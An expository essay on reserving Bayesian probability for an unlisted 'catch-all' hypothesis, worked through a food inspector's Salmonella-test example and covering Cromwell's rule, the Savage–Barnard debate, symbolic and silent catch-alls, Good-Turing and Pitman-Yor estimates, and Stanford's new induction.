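# Reserving probability for a hypothesis nobody has thought of yet

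## The problem of an incomplete list of hypotheses

Bayesian reasoning is a method for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. The agent, a person or a machine, starts with a list of hypotheses, divides a total probability of 1 among them, and shifts probability towards those that fit the observations better. If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, the calculation can still end in near certainty about a false one. One remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which means "none of the above". Statisticians and philosophers have argued about this remedy since 1959.

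### Bayes' rule on a fixed list

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the difficulty with a food safety inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legal precautions against food poisoning. She orders dishes anonymously and checks each one for a harmful strain of Salmonella with a test strip that she assumes works perfectly. She also assumes that a clean kitchen, one that takes the precautions, infects each dish with a probability of 1%, and that a careless kitchen does so with a probability of 20%. These are her listed hypotheses, the ones she has stated explicitly and can compute with.

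Bayes' rule combines two numbers for each listed hypothesis. The prior is the probability that the agent gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability that the observed data would have if the hypothesis were true. The agent multiplies the two, does the same for every hypothesis on the list, and divides each product by the sum of all the products:

posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood of H) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over the whole list)

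The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after taking the data into account. The division, which statisticians call normalizing, makes the posteriors add up to 1 again.

The inspector is undecided at the start, so she gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. She orders five dishes and all five test positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is clean, and 0.2⁵, or 3.2 in 10,000, if it is careless. Each positive strip therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the careless kitchen by 20.

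| Positive dishes so far, out of as many tested | Probability of the clean kitchen | Probability of the careless kitchen | Chance of this run in a careless kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 1 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 99.75% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.012% | 99.99% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 99.99997% | 0.032% |

After five dishes, the probability that the kitchen is clean has fallen to 3.1 in ten million. The inspector is almost certain that the kitchen is careless, although a careless kitchen would produce such a run only about once in 3,100 visits. Normalizing hides how small both likelihoods are because it keeps only their ratio.

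In the example, the five positives prompt the inspector to think of a third explanation, that something may have contaminated the strips so that every dish tests positive whatever the kitchen does. Bayes' rule alone would never have led her to this explanation, however many more dishes she tested. After a hundred positives in a row, she would still give the next dish a 20% chance of testing positive, because that is the highest chance under any hypothesis on her original list.

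### Cromwell's rule

The inspector's two listed hypotheses share the whole probability of 1, so placing them in a larger space of possibilities gives everything outside them a probability of zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore reject the reading that she had no opinion about the strips.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, pointed out that a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. The usual axioms of probability allow this, but he thought it unreasonably rigid. He proposed an extra requirement, that no probability over a finite set of values be zero, and suggested calling it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Logical questions are exempt, since a long calculation can settle the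 millionth digit of π and reduce the probability of the other nine candidates to zero.

The rule is easy to obey for a hypothesis that the agent has already written down, but Lindley's own example shows how hard it is to obey in general. A scientist watches a sequence of zeros and ones and is sure that each digit is an independent toss of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, he still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. If he instead puts some probability density on every possible bias of the coin, he will expect another zero after 100 zeros. But if the digits strictly alternate, he counts half of them as ones, goes back to predicting one half, and misses the pattern. A model in which each digit depends on the one before it fixes that, but it mishandles a sequence that repeats the triplet 011. Each model gives zero density to the patterns that the next one picks up.

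Lindley advised working with a simplified model whose probability is near one, and abandoning it when unexpected data lower that probability. He supported the first part with a short proof that if the model has probability ε of being false, calculating as though it were true changes any probability by less than 2ε. This bound is useful only if ε is still small given the data, and data like the inspector's five positives can make it large.

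Lindley also warned against reading too much into a small likelihood. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability below one in a million, but that is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. He compared two strings of digits that are equally improbable under a coin-tossing model. The first alternates strictly, and the second has a 1 at every prime-numbered place and a 0 at every composite one. He would look for a new model after seeing the first string, because it has a plausible alternative explanation, but would record the second as an odd coincidence because he thought it had none. On this view, a poor fit is a reason to doubt the list only when a hypothesis outside it could plausibly do better. This standard is hard to apply for an agent that has no idea what lies outside its list.

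### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the listed hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines it as the assumption that the prior gives some probability to the process generating the observations. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". An agent with this kind of prior makes predictions that converge on the true probabilities, and its total prediction loss has an upper limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn about one another, gives this limit as proportional to the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the truth. Cutting that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the limit.

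One guarantee holds even without realizability. *Embedded Agency* describes it by treating the hypotheses as experts and the probabilities as the agent's trust in them. The agent never does worse than any expert on the list by more than a fixed amount, which depends on its initial trust in that expert. The inspector's priors are one half, so the probability she gives to any run of results is always at least half of what the careless-kitchen hypothesis gives it. This helps her little if the strips are contaminated, because the probability she gives to the results then falls by a further factor of about five with every dish, relative to what the true explanation gives them.

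Anything beyond this kind of relative accuracy can fail. The essay lists a posterior that oscillates forever, probabilities that do not match frequencies, arbitrarily bad estimates of quantities such as an average, and wrong conclusions about hidden variables and causes. The inspector's kitchen can illustrate the oscillation. Suppose the strips are fine and the kitchen infects about 6.6% of its dishes, a rate that neither listed hypothesis allows. One infected dish multiplies the odds on "careless" by 20, and each uninfected dish multiplies them by about 0.81, so about fourteen uninfected dishes cancel one infected dish. At 6.6% the two effects balance on average. The odds then wander without limit in both directions, so with enough dishes the inspector will be almost sure that the kitchen is clean, later almost sure that it is careless, and so on without end.

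In general, the inspector cannot check whether the truth is on her list. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves that no procedure can verify this property, called realizability, from data in every case. The proof uses a list with a single hypothesis, that every item has an even chance of being labelled 0 or 1. In one world this is true. In the others, a fixed function drawn at random determines each item's label in advance, and the hypothesis is badly wrong. When the number of possible items is large enough compared with the sample, the learner almost never sees the same item twice, so the fixed labels look exactly like coin tosses, and no algorithm can tell the two situations apart much better than by guessing. No alarm can therefore catch every missing hypothesis, though this is a worst-case result, and the inspector's case is milder because her strips produce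 an obvious pattern.

*Embedded Agency* also gives a reason to expect that the hypotheses of an agent that is part of its environment will normally not include the true one. To model the environment in every detail, the agent would have to model itself in every detail, and its mind is too small to hold such a model.

### "Something else"

Leonard Savage, an American statistician who advocated treating probability as personal degree of belief, lectured at a seminar in London in 1959. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) contains the lecture and the discussion. In part of that discussion, transcribed in *The “catch-all” factor*, the British statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the agent has considered every possibility, and that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. He concluded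 that it was better to speak of likelihoods, which compare one hypothesis with another and need no complete list.

Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding a catch-all, "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague, and called that an unpleasant reality. He thought the probability of "something else" was poorly defined but usually very small, and that the catch-all was workable so long as one could believe in good faith that "something else" was improbable. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Anyone who asks for it assumes that it exists, but californium might turn straight from solid to gas, or soften gradually like glass. Bayes' rule will still give a posterior for the melting point on the condition that one exists, and that calculation uses neither the prior nor the likelihood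 of the alternatives.

Lindley held the same view. He said that a posterior concerns the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that if somebody arrives tomorrow with a brilliant new one, "well of course we bring it in". The statistician M. S. Bartlett objected that this was inconsistent, since the new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley replied that the earlier prior might be ε rather than zero, and that he did not care what it was as long as it was not one.

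Barnard objected that ε could be anything up to one, and that unless somebody fixes it the posteriors have no definite values. He then imagined experiments on two pennies, each giving a probability of one third that the penny is unbiased, but with different lists of alternatives. He saw no reason to act alike in both cases, because the two probabilities rest on different conditions. Lindley answered that a third is a third and that he would bet at 2 to 1. "Only if you knew that the condition was true, but you do not," said Barnard. Good, another participant, suggested a conditional bet, which counts only if the condition holds. Barnard agreed that one could make such a bet, but said that this was not what they were aiming at. Likelihoods already give the odds between two named hypotheses, but only probability is supposed to give the odds on one hypothesis against "the rest of the universe".

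Savage and Lindley are right about comparisons. The inspector's odds of 3.2 million to one between a careless and a clean kitchen hold whether or not she has thought of the strips. Barnard's point matters as soon as she has to act. If she closes the restaurant, she closes it whether or not her condition was true, and nobody reverses the decision if the strips later turn out to be bad. Savage's proviso also fails here, since after five positives she can hardly say that "something else" is rather improbable. Barnard also asked what "something else" predicts for the toss of a penny, and that question proved the hardest to answer.

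In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony included the catch-all in a theory of scientific inference that he called tempered personalism. In this theory, probabilities are personal degrees of belief, as Savage held, but they must meet certain conditions. *Vindication*, Shimony's later reply to his critic Paul Teller, restates the central condition, that a seriously proposed hypothesis must receive a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation. Shimony credited the idea to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who had put it forward in 1939. Inference then covers the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed and a catch-all for the rest, but Shimony declined to give the catch-all a numerical probability.

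Teller complained that "seriously proposed" had no clear meaning. Shimony conceded that a precise definition would be arbitrary and that having none would leave a great deal to personal judgment. He settled for the rough criterion that a proposal is serious if it arises in circumstances that have favoured good guesses in the past. He also defended giving serious proposals priority over unsuggested ones. An investigator who suspects a biased sample can run a separate check for that bias, but one who lets unspecified suspicions undermine every check will never learn anything. The catch-all carries this risk, because an inspector who gives "something else" too much probability will distrust sound strips along with bad ones.

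The modern definition is broader than Shimony's examples. Wenmackers and Romeijn define the catch-all as the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Formally, it is the set of all probability assignments to the data that no listed hypothesis covers. Doctors use an informal version of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of symptoms that come from an unknown disease not on the list. The catch-all's share is the probability that an agent currently gives it, and its starting share is that probability before any data.

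### An agent that can ask

Savage and Shimony were thinking of scientists, who can stop and think up a new theory. The same method might serve a machine that can either act on its own or ask a person. Several such machines have been designed, and most of them ask when the listed hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses one that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The machine keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and sets aside those with too little weight. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the leftover is the probability that the machine asks the demonstrator to decide.

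They tested it on a toy problem in which a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The list contained about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the machine asked for help about 487 times per run, roughly 1.5% of the steps, and no client ever left. The true demonstrator was on the list in every run, and the theorems also assume that it is.

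The inspector's case shows what can happen when that assumption fails. After five positive dishes, any cutoff above about three in ten million eliminates the hypothesis that the kitchen is clean. Only one hypothesis is left, so no disagreement is possible, and a machine built on this rule would proceed against the restaurant without asking anyone.

A machine that reserved probability for the catch-all could instead ask once that probability passed a threshold. This rule acts as an alarm, and a false alarm is a request it triggers when a listed hypothesis is true. If the inspector had followed this rule, she might have stopped after the third or fourth positive and sent the strips to a laboratory before accusing anyone. Whether she would have stopped in time depends on how much probability she gave "something else" at the start, and on how likely she thought a positive strip would be if "something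 else" were true.

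## Choosing a number, a symbol or silence for the catch-all

Writers disagree about how to treat the catch-all's prior probability and the likelihood it gives the data. Some would use numbers, others letters or ranges, and others would leave both quantities out of the calculation.

### Bayes' rule with a catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn write the starting share as τ, the Greek letter tau, and the likelihood of the data under the catch-all as x. They multiply every listed prior by 1 − τ, so that the list and the catch-all together still add up to 1. Let A be the average likelihood on the list, in which each hypothesis counts in proportion to the prior it would have without a catch-all. Bayes' rule then gives

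posterior of H = (1 − τ) × (prior of H without a catch-all) × (likelihood of H) ÷ [(1 − τ) × A + τ × x]

share after the data = τ × x ÷ [(1 − τ) × A + τ × x]

For the inspector's five positive dishes, A is 1.6 in 10,000, halfway between the likelihoods of the clean and the careless kitchen. If τ is zero, the first formula reduces to the ordinary one, and she is again nearly certain that the kitchen is careless.

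The second formula implies that the data multiply the odds on the catch-all by x ÷ A. The catch-all's share therefore grows, whatever its initial size, whenever "something else" predicted the data better than the list did on average. In the inspector's case, it grows if x is above 1.6 in 10,000. An agent needs to know x, but not τ, to tell whether that share should rise or fall.

### A definite number

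Savage wanted to treat the catch-all like any other hypothesis. In a discussion he published with colleagues, he said that nothing stops a person from having probabilities given "something else". He thought these mean the same in practice as any other probabilities, though they are likely to be "particularly intuitive as opposed to reasoned". With numbers for both τ and x, an agent can do everything Bayesian reasoning promises. It can give the careless kitchen an unconditional probability, and it can ask for help when the catch-all's share passes a fixed level.

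The answer depends heavily on the intuitive number. Suppose the inspector starts by giving "something else" a 1% share. If she thinks it would produce five positives one time in a hundred, its share rises to 39% after she sees them. If she thinks it would do so one time in a thousand, its share rises only to 6%. An alarm set at 20% would sound only in the first case, and she has no obvious reason to prefer one guess to the other.

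### Shimony's refusal

Shimony wanted the theory to include a catch-all but not to give it a number. According to the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Shimony thought experience shows that the hypotheses of serious scientists sometimes succeed, so their priors should not be negligible. But he thought it also shows that science is difficult and frustrating, so these priors should be fairly low. That leaves a fairly high prior for the catch-all.

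Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with Shimony that the catch-all should not get a definite value. They argue that scientists judge a new theory's prior by comparing the theory with others, and that this method fails for the catch-all because no scientific theory produces it. They think the catch-all's likelihood should stay imprecise too, so they decline to spread probability over the possibilities inside it.

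This argument is weaker than it looks. Salmon himself treats priors as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed, and he remarks that scientists have often chosen among hypotheses before anyone had thought of the successful one. Someone could try to count those cases, and a rough count would give a rough number. "Fairly high" is already a rough estimate. An agent that refuses to go further also has no alarm, because it can only call the catch-all "fairly high" both before and after the five dishes.

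### A symbol

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their first version of the catch-all "vocal". The agent mentions the catch-all in every calculation but leaves τ and x as letters, with τ somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. Applied to the inspector, the formula becomes

posterior of "careless" = (1 − τ) × 0.5 × 0.00032 ÷ [(1 − τ) × 0.00016 + τ × x]

The posterior of "clean" has the same denominator and the same factor 1 − τ, so both cancel when she divides one posterior by the other. The careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as the clean one, whatever values the letters take.

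The symbolic version does not determine the absolute probability of the careless kitchen. If τ is 1% and x is zero, the probability is 99.99997%. If τ is one half and x is 1, it is 0.016%. The change that the evidence makes can't be calculated either, because the prior of "careless" is now (1 − τ) ÷ 2 and its posterior contains a different unknown factor.

Barnard had made this objection to Lindley's ε in 1959, saying that the normalization "has gone west". He also remarked that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance". Mathematicians usually use ε for something tiny, but nothing in Lindley's proposal required it to be.

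A critic may complain that the unknown factors soon "infect" every probability in the calculation. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this consequence, answering that an agent who wants room for new theories has to leave part of its probabilities unspecified. Their framework therefore guides the agent's beliefs only while the agent supposes, without committing to it, that one of the listed hypotheses is true.

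Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, doubt that τ has a definite meaning. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe it variously as unknown, undefined, indefinite and unspecified, which are not equivalent. If τ has a value that the agent does not know, there is a fact about whether it is below, say, one third, and that value limits how much probability a new hypothesis can take from the catch-all. If τ has no value, it is unclear that it limits anything, and an agent could take any prior it liked from the catch-all. The first reading is also strange, since τ is supposed to be the agent's own degree of belief and the agent does not know it.

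Sterkenburg and de Heide add that the lack of a limit may not trouble Wenmackers and Romeijn, and in one respect it helps them. A reserve of definite size shrinks each time a new theory draws on it, so late theories may start with hopelessly small priors. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that this worry disappears when τ has no definite value and returns as soon as somebody fixes one. But the lack of a value also makes τ a poor basis for an alarm, because a rule such as "ask when the share passes 20%" needs a share that can be compared with 20%.

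### Comparing the listed theories only

Since the ratios survive, Salmon thought nothing more was needed. He considered the prior of the catch-all a lesser problem than its likelihood, which he called utterly intractable. The catch-all amounts to the claim that some hypothesis nobody has thought of yet, or nobody takes seriously, is true. Some of these hypotheses would make the present evidence certain, but we can't infer from this how probable the evidence is on all of them taken together. Salmon argued that working this out would require guessing the future history of science.

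He also thought it illegitimate simply to leave the term out, so he compared theories instead of evaluating them one at a time. In *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), Salmon writes Bayes' rule for two rival theories and divides one equation by the other, which cancels both the prior and the likelihood of the catch-all. Under the resulting rule, a scientist who prefers one theory should switch to its rival when the evidence favours the rival by a larger factor than the priors favoured the original. Salmon took from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn the idea that scientists only ever choose between theories, because they abandon an old one only when they have another to replace it.

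The proposal answers Barnard only in part. Salmon's ratios include the priors, which likelihoods leave out, but they do not give the odds on a theory against everything else. Salmon acknowledges that his formulas do not evaluate individual theories.

One of Salmon's own examples shows what the comparison misses. In the 1830s physicists were choosing between a wave theory and a particle theory of light. The Scottish optician David Brewster had found that some gases absorb light of one precise colour but let very similar colours through. He could not see how waves in an elastic medium would do this, and he had no particle explanation either. The dark lines that this absorption leaves in the spectrum of sunlight later turned out to be closely connected with the structure of atoms, and neither theory could have accounted for them. Salmon comments that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking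 very strong at this point". The ratio between the wave and particle theories could not have reflected this, because it does not change when both theories fail equally badly on the same evidence.

### Silence

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's "silent" version, the agent assigns neither a number nor a symbol to the catch-all's prior and likelihood, and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the current list. They argue that the symbolic version yields only comparisons in the end, so the agent may as well skip the extra notation. For the inspector, the silent version gives the same 99.99997% as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but adds the condition "if the kitchen is either clean or careless in the way I have assumed".

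Savage and Lindley had defended much the same position in 1959. The statistician Egon Pearson, who was present, pointed out the danger. Savage and colleagues record his suggestion that people start out knowing perfectly well that the probabilities are conditional, "and when you come to the answer you forget about it".

Sterkenburg and de Heide nevertheless prefer silence to symbols. Statisticians routinely calculate on the assumption of a model without committing to its truth, and the silent version describes that practice accurately. They admit that it leaves the agent's unconditional beliefs unspecified, and that some readers may think it too loose to count as Bayesian. They cite the philosopher Colin Howson as the most relaxed on this point. He replied "so what?" to the worry that an agent's probabilities may be inconsistent over time.

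Silence is a reasonable choice for a statistician who rereads the assumptions before acting. But if a machine must decide by itself when to ask for help, silence removes the probability that was supposed to trigger the request. Each further positive dish pushes the conditional probability of the careless kitchen closer to 1, so the machine appears more certain as its list of hypotheses becomes less adequate.

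The likelihoods are still available. Wenmackers and Romeijn think that a very low likelihood on every listed hypothesis may be enough to start the search for a new one, provided that the agent could have seen data with a higher likelihood. The inspector's data meet this condition, because a careless kitchen would give five negative strips with a probability of 33%, about a thousand times the probability of five positive ones. Twenty tosses of a fair coin do not meet it, because every sequence is equally improbable. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention that statistical scores for comparing models could settle how low is too low, and compared with what, but they leave such scores outside their framework.

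### Silence until doubt arises

Wenmackers and Romeijn themselves recommend a hybrid, in which the agent stays silent in ordinary work and becomes vocal only when its list of hypotheses changes. It then takes a prior for the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, recalculates everything, and falls silent again once it is satisfied with the longer list. They compare the silent periods to what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers work within an accepted theory, and the vocal periods to scientific revolutions.

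The inspector enters the vocal phase only once she has thought of contaminated strips. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's formal statement of the hybrid, the arrival of a new hypothesis triggers this phase. By then she has already become suspicious and had the idea, and neither came from the calculation. A machine that could not think of contaminated strips would stay in the silent phase however many dishes tested positive. The hybrid therefore helps only after a new hypothesis arrives, and it gives the machine no reason to look for one.

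Wenmackers and Romeijn sketch one way to include the doubt in the model. The agent could give the catch-all an infinitesimal probability, small enough to ignore in normal use. Strongly disconfirming evidence would then make the data so improbable under the listed hypotheses that the catch-all was no longer negligible by comparison. This works only if "infinitesimal" is a relative term. Five positives multiply the odds on the catch-all by at most 6,250, and a strict infinitesimal stays infinitesimal when multiplied by any finite number. If the term only means "negligible for present purposes", somebody has to decide when the purposes have changed, which amounts to choosing a number.

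### An interval

An agent can also give a range for a probability. The philosopher Henry Kyburg describes the general method in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*. The agent starts with a set of probability distributions, applies Bayes' rule to each one that gives the data a positive probability, and keeps all the results. Kyburg notes that the statistician Ronald Fisher rejected this method because he allowed Bayes' theorem only where an exact prior exists. Kyburg thought the method made a wider use of Bayesian inference in science more plausible. He conceded that it does not fully follow the Bayesian program, since most Bayesians want a reasoner to begin with a single coherent distribution.

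The symbolic version is already an interval of this kind, with the widest possible limits. If τ and x can each be anything from 0 to 1, the share can be almost anything after any data. An agent has to narrow at least one of them to gain anything. If the inspector fixes her starting share at 1% but has no idea what "something else" predicts, x can still be anything from 0 to 1. After five positives, the share then ranges from zero at x = 0 to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00016), or 98%, at x = 1.

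| Positive dishes in a row | Average likelihood on the list (A) | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.40% | 0% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.080% | 0% | 93% |
| 5 | 0.016% | 0% | 98% |

The evidence has replaced her precise probability for the careless kitchen with an almost uninformative range, from 1.6% to nearly 100%, although careless is still 3.2 million times as probable as clean. The range at least represents her position honestly, and it is a reason not to close the restaurant on the strength of the 99.99997%.

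The interval alone does not make a usable alarm. The lower end stays at zero as long as x = 0 is allowed, so an alarm attached to it would never sound. An alarm attached to the upper end would sound on almost any long record, because x = 1 allows for a hypothesis that made the exact sequence certain in advance. On short records, the upper end passes 50% at the third positive dish but would be only 1.6% after five negative ones. But suppose the inspector tests twenty dishes in a careless kitchen and finds four positives, exactly the number she should expect. Any particular order of sixteen negatives and four positives has a probability of about 4.5 in 100,000 in such a kitchen, and the upper end climbs to 99.8%.

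The upper end also depends on how she records the same test results. If she writes down only that four of the twenty dishes tested positive, and not their order, a careless kitchen would produce that result with a probability of 22%, and the upper end falls to 8.5%.

Narrower limits on x would help. If the inspector said that "something else" would produce five positives at least one time in a hundred, the lower end of the range would rise from zero to 39%, and an alarm set at 20% would sound for any x within those limits. But this is a claim about what the unknown hypothesis predicts, and Salmon thought nobody could make such a claim reliably.

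## Setting the starting share

The 1% that the inspector gave "something else" in these calculations was a guess. A better number could come from records of how often past cases had a cause that nobody had listed, from the history of science, or from people's judgment. Even the difference between two very small starting shares matters, because surprising data can multiply the odds on the catch-all by thousands.

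### Counting past surprises

Suppose the inspector's office keeps a file of 200 past incidents, each an inspection with a puzzling result whose cause a laboratory later established. The file contains 40 different causes, and 12 of them appear only once. How likely is the next incident to have a cause that is not in the file?

The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation belongs to a kind never seen before, which statisticians call the missing mass. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. For the file, that gives 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. Alan Turing worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953.

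The reasoning takes two steps. Suppose that cause i is behind any given incident with probability pᵢ, independently of the other incidents. Cause i is absent from all n incidents with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and if it is absent, it adds pᵢ to the missing mass. Summing over all causes, known and unknown, gives

expected missing mass after n incidents = sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Cause i appears exactly once with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the n incidents could be the one it caused. Summing again and dividing by n gives

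expected number of causes seen once ÷ n = sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a file with one incident fewer, and it overstates the missing mass of the full file by less than 1/n on average. It doesn't require knowing the probabilities pᵢ or how many causes exist. A thought experiment shows the same result without algebra. If we remove one incident from the file at random and treat it as the next to happen, its cause is new only if no other incident in the file shares it, which is true of 12 of the 200 incidents.

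The estimate is fairly rough for a file of this size. A count of about 12 rare causes would typically vary by three or four between such files, which changes the estimate by about two percentage points. If every cause in the file has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, which violates Cromwell's rule.

The estimate's assumptions cause more trouble than its sampling error. It assumes that future incidents will come from the same mixture of causes as past ones, so a new supplier or brand of test strip makes the old counts a poor guide. It also assumes that incidents are independent, but an outbreak that produces thirty reports with one cause is closer to one observation than to thirty. Finally, it assumes that the cause of every incident was found. If the office left 15 unexplained incidents out of the file, and each had its own unknown cause, the correct figure would be 27 ÷ 215,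 or about 13%. The estimate also depends on how finely the office sorts causes, because splitting "contaminated strips" by batch would create more causes that appear only once.

The inspector needs a starting share based on all inspections, including the uneventful ones. The 6% comes only from inspections that had already produced a puzzling result, so starting at 6% and then updating on the five positive dishes would count that result twice. If the 200 incidents came out of 2,000 inspections, and the other 1,800 had familiar explanations, the estimate falls to 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%.

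She lists only two hypotheses, far fewer than the causes in the file, so her catch-all has to cover the known causes she left out as well as the unknown ones. If about 20 of the 2,000 inspections had a known cause she left out, she should add 1 percentage point and start at about 1.6%. Contaminated strips may well be among those known causes, in which case it would be better to read the file and add them to her list.

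### Priors that leave room for new kinds

A Bayesian agent can also build the chance of a new kind into its prior. The Dirichlet process, which the statistician Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973, is a prior that sets no limit on the number of kinds. One way to picture it is an urn that starts with a single black ball of weight a. Drawing the black ball means meeting a new cause, and the agent puts it back together with a ball of weight 1 in a colour not used before. Drawing a coloured ball means that an old cause has recurred, and the agent puts it back with another of the same colour. After n draws the coloured balls weigh n in total, so

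chance that the next cause is new = a ÷ (n + a)

The formula contains only a and n, so with a = 13, the chance of a new cause after 200 incidents is 6.1% whether all 200 had the same cause or each had a different one. This is strange, because an inspector should expect another new cause after seeing 200 different ones, but not after seeing the same one 200 times.

An agent that is unsure about a can learn it from the data, and the chance of a new cause then also depends on the number of distinct causes seen so far. For 40 causes in 200 incidents, the best-fitting value of a is about 15, which makes the chance of a new cause about 7%. The number of causes seen only once still has no effect. If all 40 causes had appeared several times, the estimate would still be about 7%, although there would be much less reason to expect a new cause.

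The Pitman-Yor process, named after the mathematicians Jim Pitman and Marc Yor, adds a second setting, a discount d between 0 and 1. The agent subtracts d from the count of every cause seen so far and gives the total to new causes. If k is the number of distinct causes in the file, then

chance that the next cause is new = (a + d × k) ÷ (n + a)

A varied record now raises the chance of another surprise. The table compares the methods on three imaginary files of 200 incidents each, with all settings fixed in advance.

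| File of 200 incidents | Good-Turing | Dirichlet, a = 13 | Pitman-Yor, a = 1, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cause every time | 0% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 40 causes, 12 of them seen once | 6.0% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| A different cause every time | 100% | 6.1% | 30% |

Good-Turing and Pitman-Yor agree closely in the middle row because, in long records from a Pitman-Yor process, the fraction of kinds that appear only once settles at d. The product d × k is then about the number of kinds seen once, and dividing it by n gives roughly the Good-Turing estimate. The Pitman-Yor formula has the advantage of never reaching exactly zero when a is positive, but it assumes that new kinds keep appearing forever, with the number of kinds growing as a power of n. If a kitchen can go wrong in only fifty ways, the formula will still reserve probability for a new one after inspectors have seen all fifty.

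### A new kind is not a missing law

All these methods estimate the chance that the next case is of a new kind. The inspector can use that estimate when asking what caused today's results, because each inspection is a fresh draw from a population of causes. The estimate is unsuitable when the catch-all means that a general law is missing from the list.

The kitchen that infects 6.6% of its dishes illustrates the difference. After 10,000 dishes from this kitchen, the inspector has seen only positive and negative results, each hundreds of times. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind of result is therefore zero, even though neither of her listed hypotheses is true.

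The missing mass can also be high when the true hypothesis is already on the list. Suppose somebody draws 200 times from a drum of a million numbered tickets, returning each ticket before drawing the next. Nearly every draw produces a new number, so the missing mass is close to 100%. But the true hypothesis, that every ticket is equally likely, may have been on the list from the start.

A general law applies to all the data at once, so collecting more data does not give a larger sample of laws. If an agent wants to use counting to estimate the probability that its hypotheses omit the true law, it needs a set of earlier questions about laws whose answers were later found. The history of science is the obvious place to look for such questions.

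### The record of science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists regularly fail to think of theories that later scientists take seriously. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, reconstructs this argument, which Stanford calls the new induction. According to the argument, past scientists typically failed to think of alternatives to their successful theories, so present scientists are probably failing in the same way. Nobody should therefore believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on eliminative inference, which means ruling out every candidate but one and accepting the one left.

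Eliminative inference is sound when the list of hypotheses is complete. If one of five people in a cut-off manor house must be the murderer, and the evidence clears four of them, the fifth did it. Stanford accepts such inferences in everyday cases, but doubts them for theories about remote subjects, such as the constitution of matter or the Earth's distant past, because he thinks nobody can be confident of having listed every hypothesis.

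According to an older argument, the pessimistic induction, today's successful theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past turned out to be false. Stanford's version is more relevant to the catch-all because it implies that the list of candidate hypotheses is too short.

Magnus also identifies the difficulty in turning the history into a number. The pessimistic induction counts theories, and it is unclear how to tell one theory from two, or how much attention a theory needs before it counts as considered. The new induction counts scientists, and a definite number of them lived between 1800 and 1850. But they are not a good sample for estimating the starting share, because physicists of the same period learned from the same books and had much the same theories in mind. If a thousand of them all missed the same theory, that is something like one failure.

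Counting episodes instead leads to another error, which Magnus notes the philosopher Marc Lange calls the turnover fallacy. Suppose nine fields have each kept a single theory from the start, while a tenth has discarded thirty and now holds its thirty-first. Of the forty theories ever accepted, thirty were false, which suggests a failure rate of 75%. But nine of the ten current theories come from fields that have never replaced one. A single 75% rate for all of science would be far too high for those nine fields and probably too low for the tenth.

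Magnus draws a related distinction between wholesale arguments, which support a verdict on science in general, and retail arguments, which concern a specific kind of claim. He thinks that Stanford's argument works only as a retail argument, where it depends on whether scientists reached the claim by elimination and whether they had good reason to think their list of alternatives was complete. He points out that a wholesale version would have to show that the missing theories were as well supported by the evidence of their time as the accepted ones. He gives the example of special relativity in 1785, when every object physicists had observed moved far too slowly for relativistic effects to show, so they could not have distinguished relativity from Newtonian mechanics by measurement. But Magnus argues that relativity would have been a sceptical fantasy by the standards of the day, and that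 physicists would have been right to set it aside.

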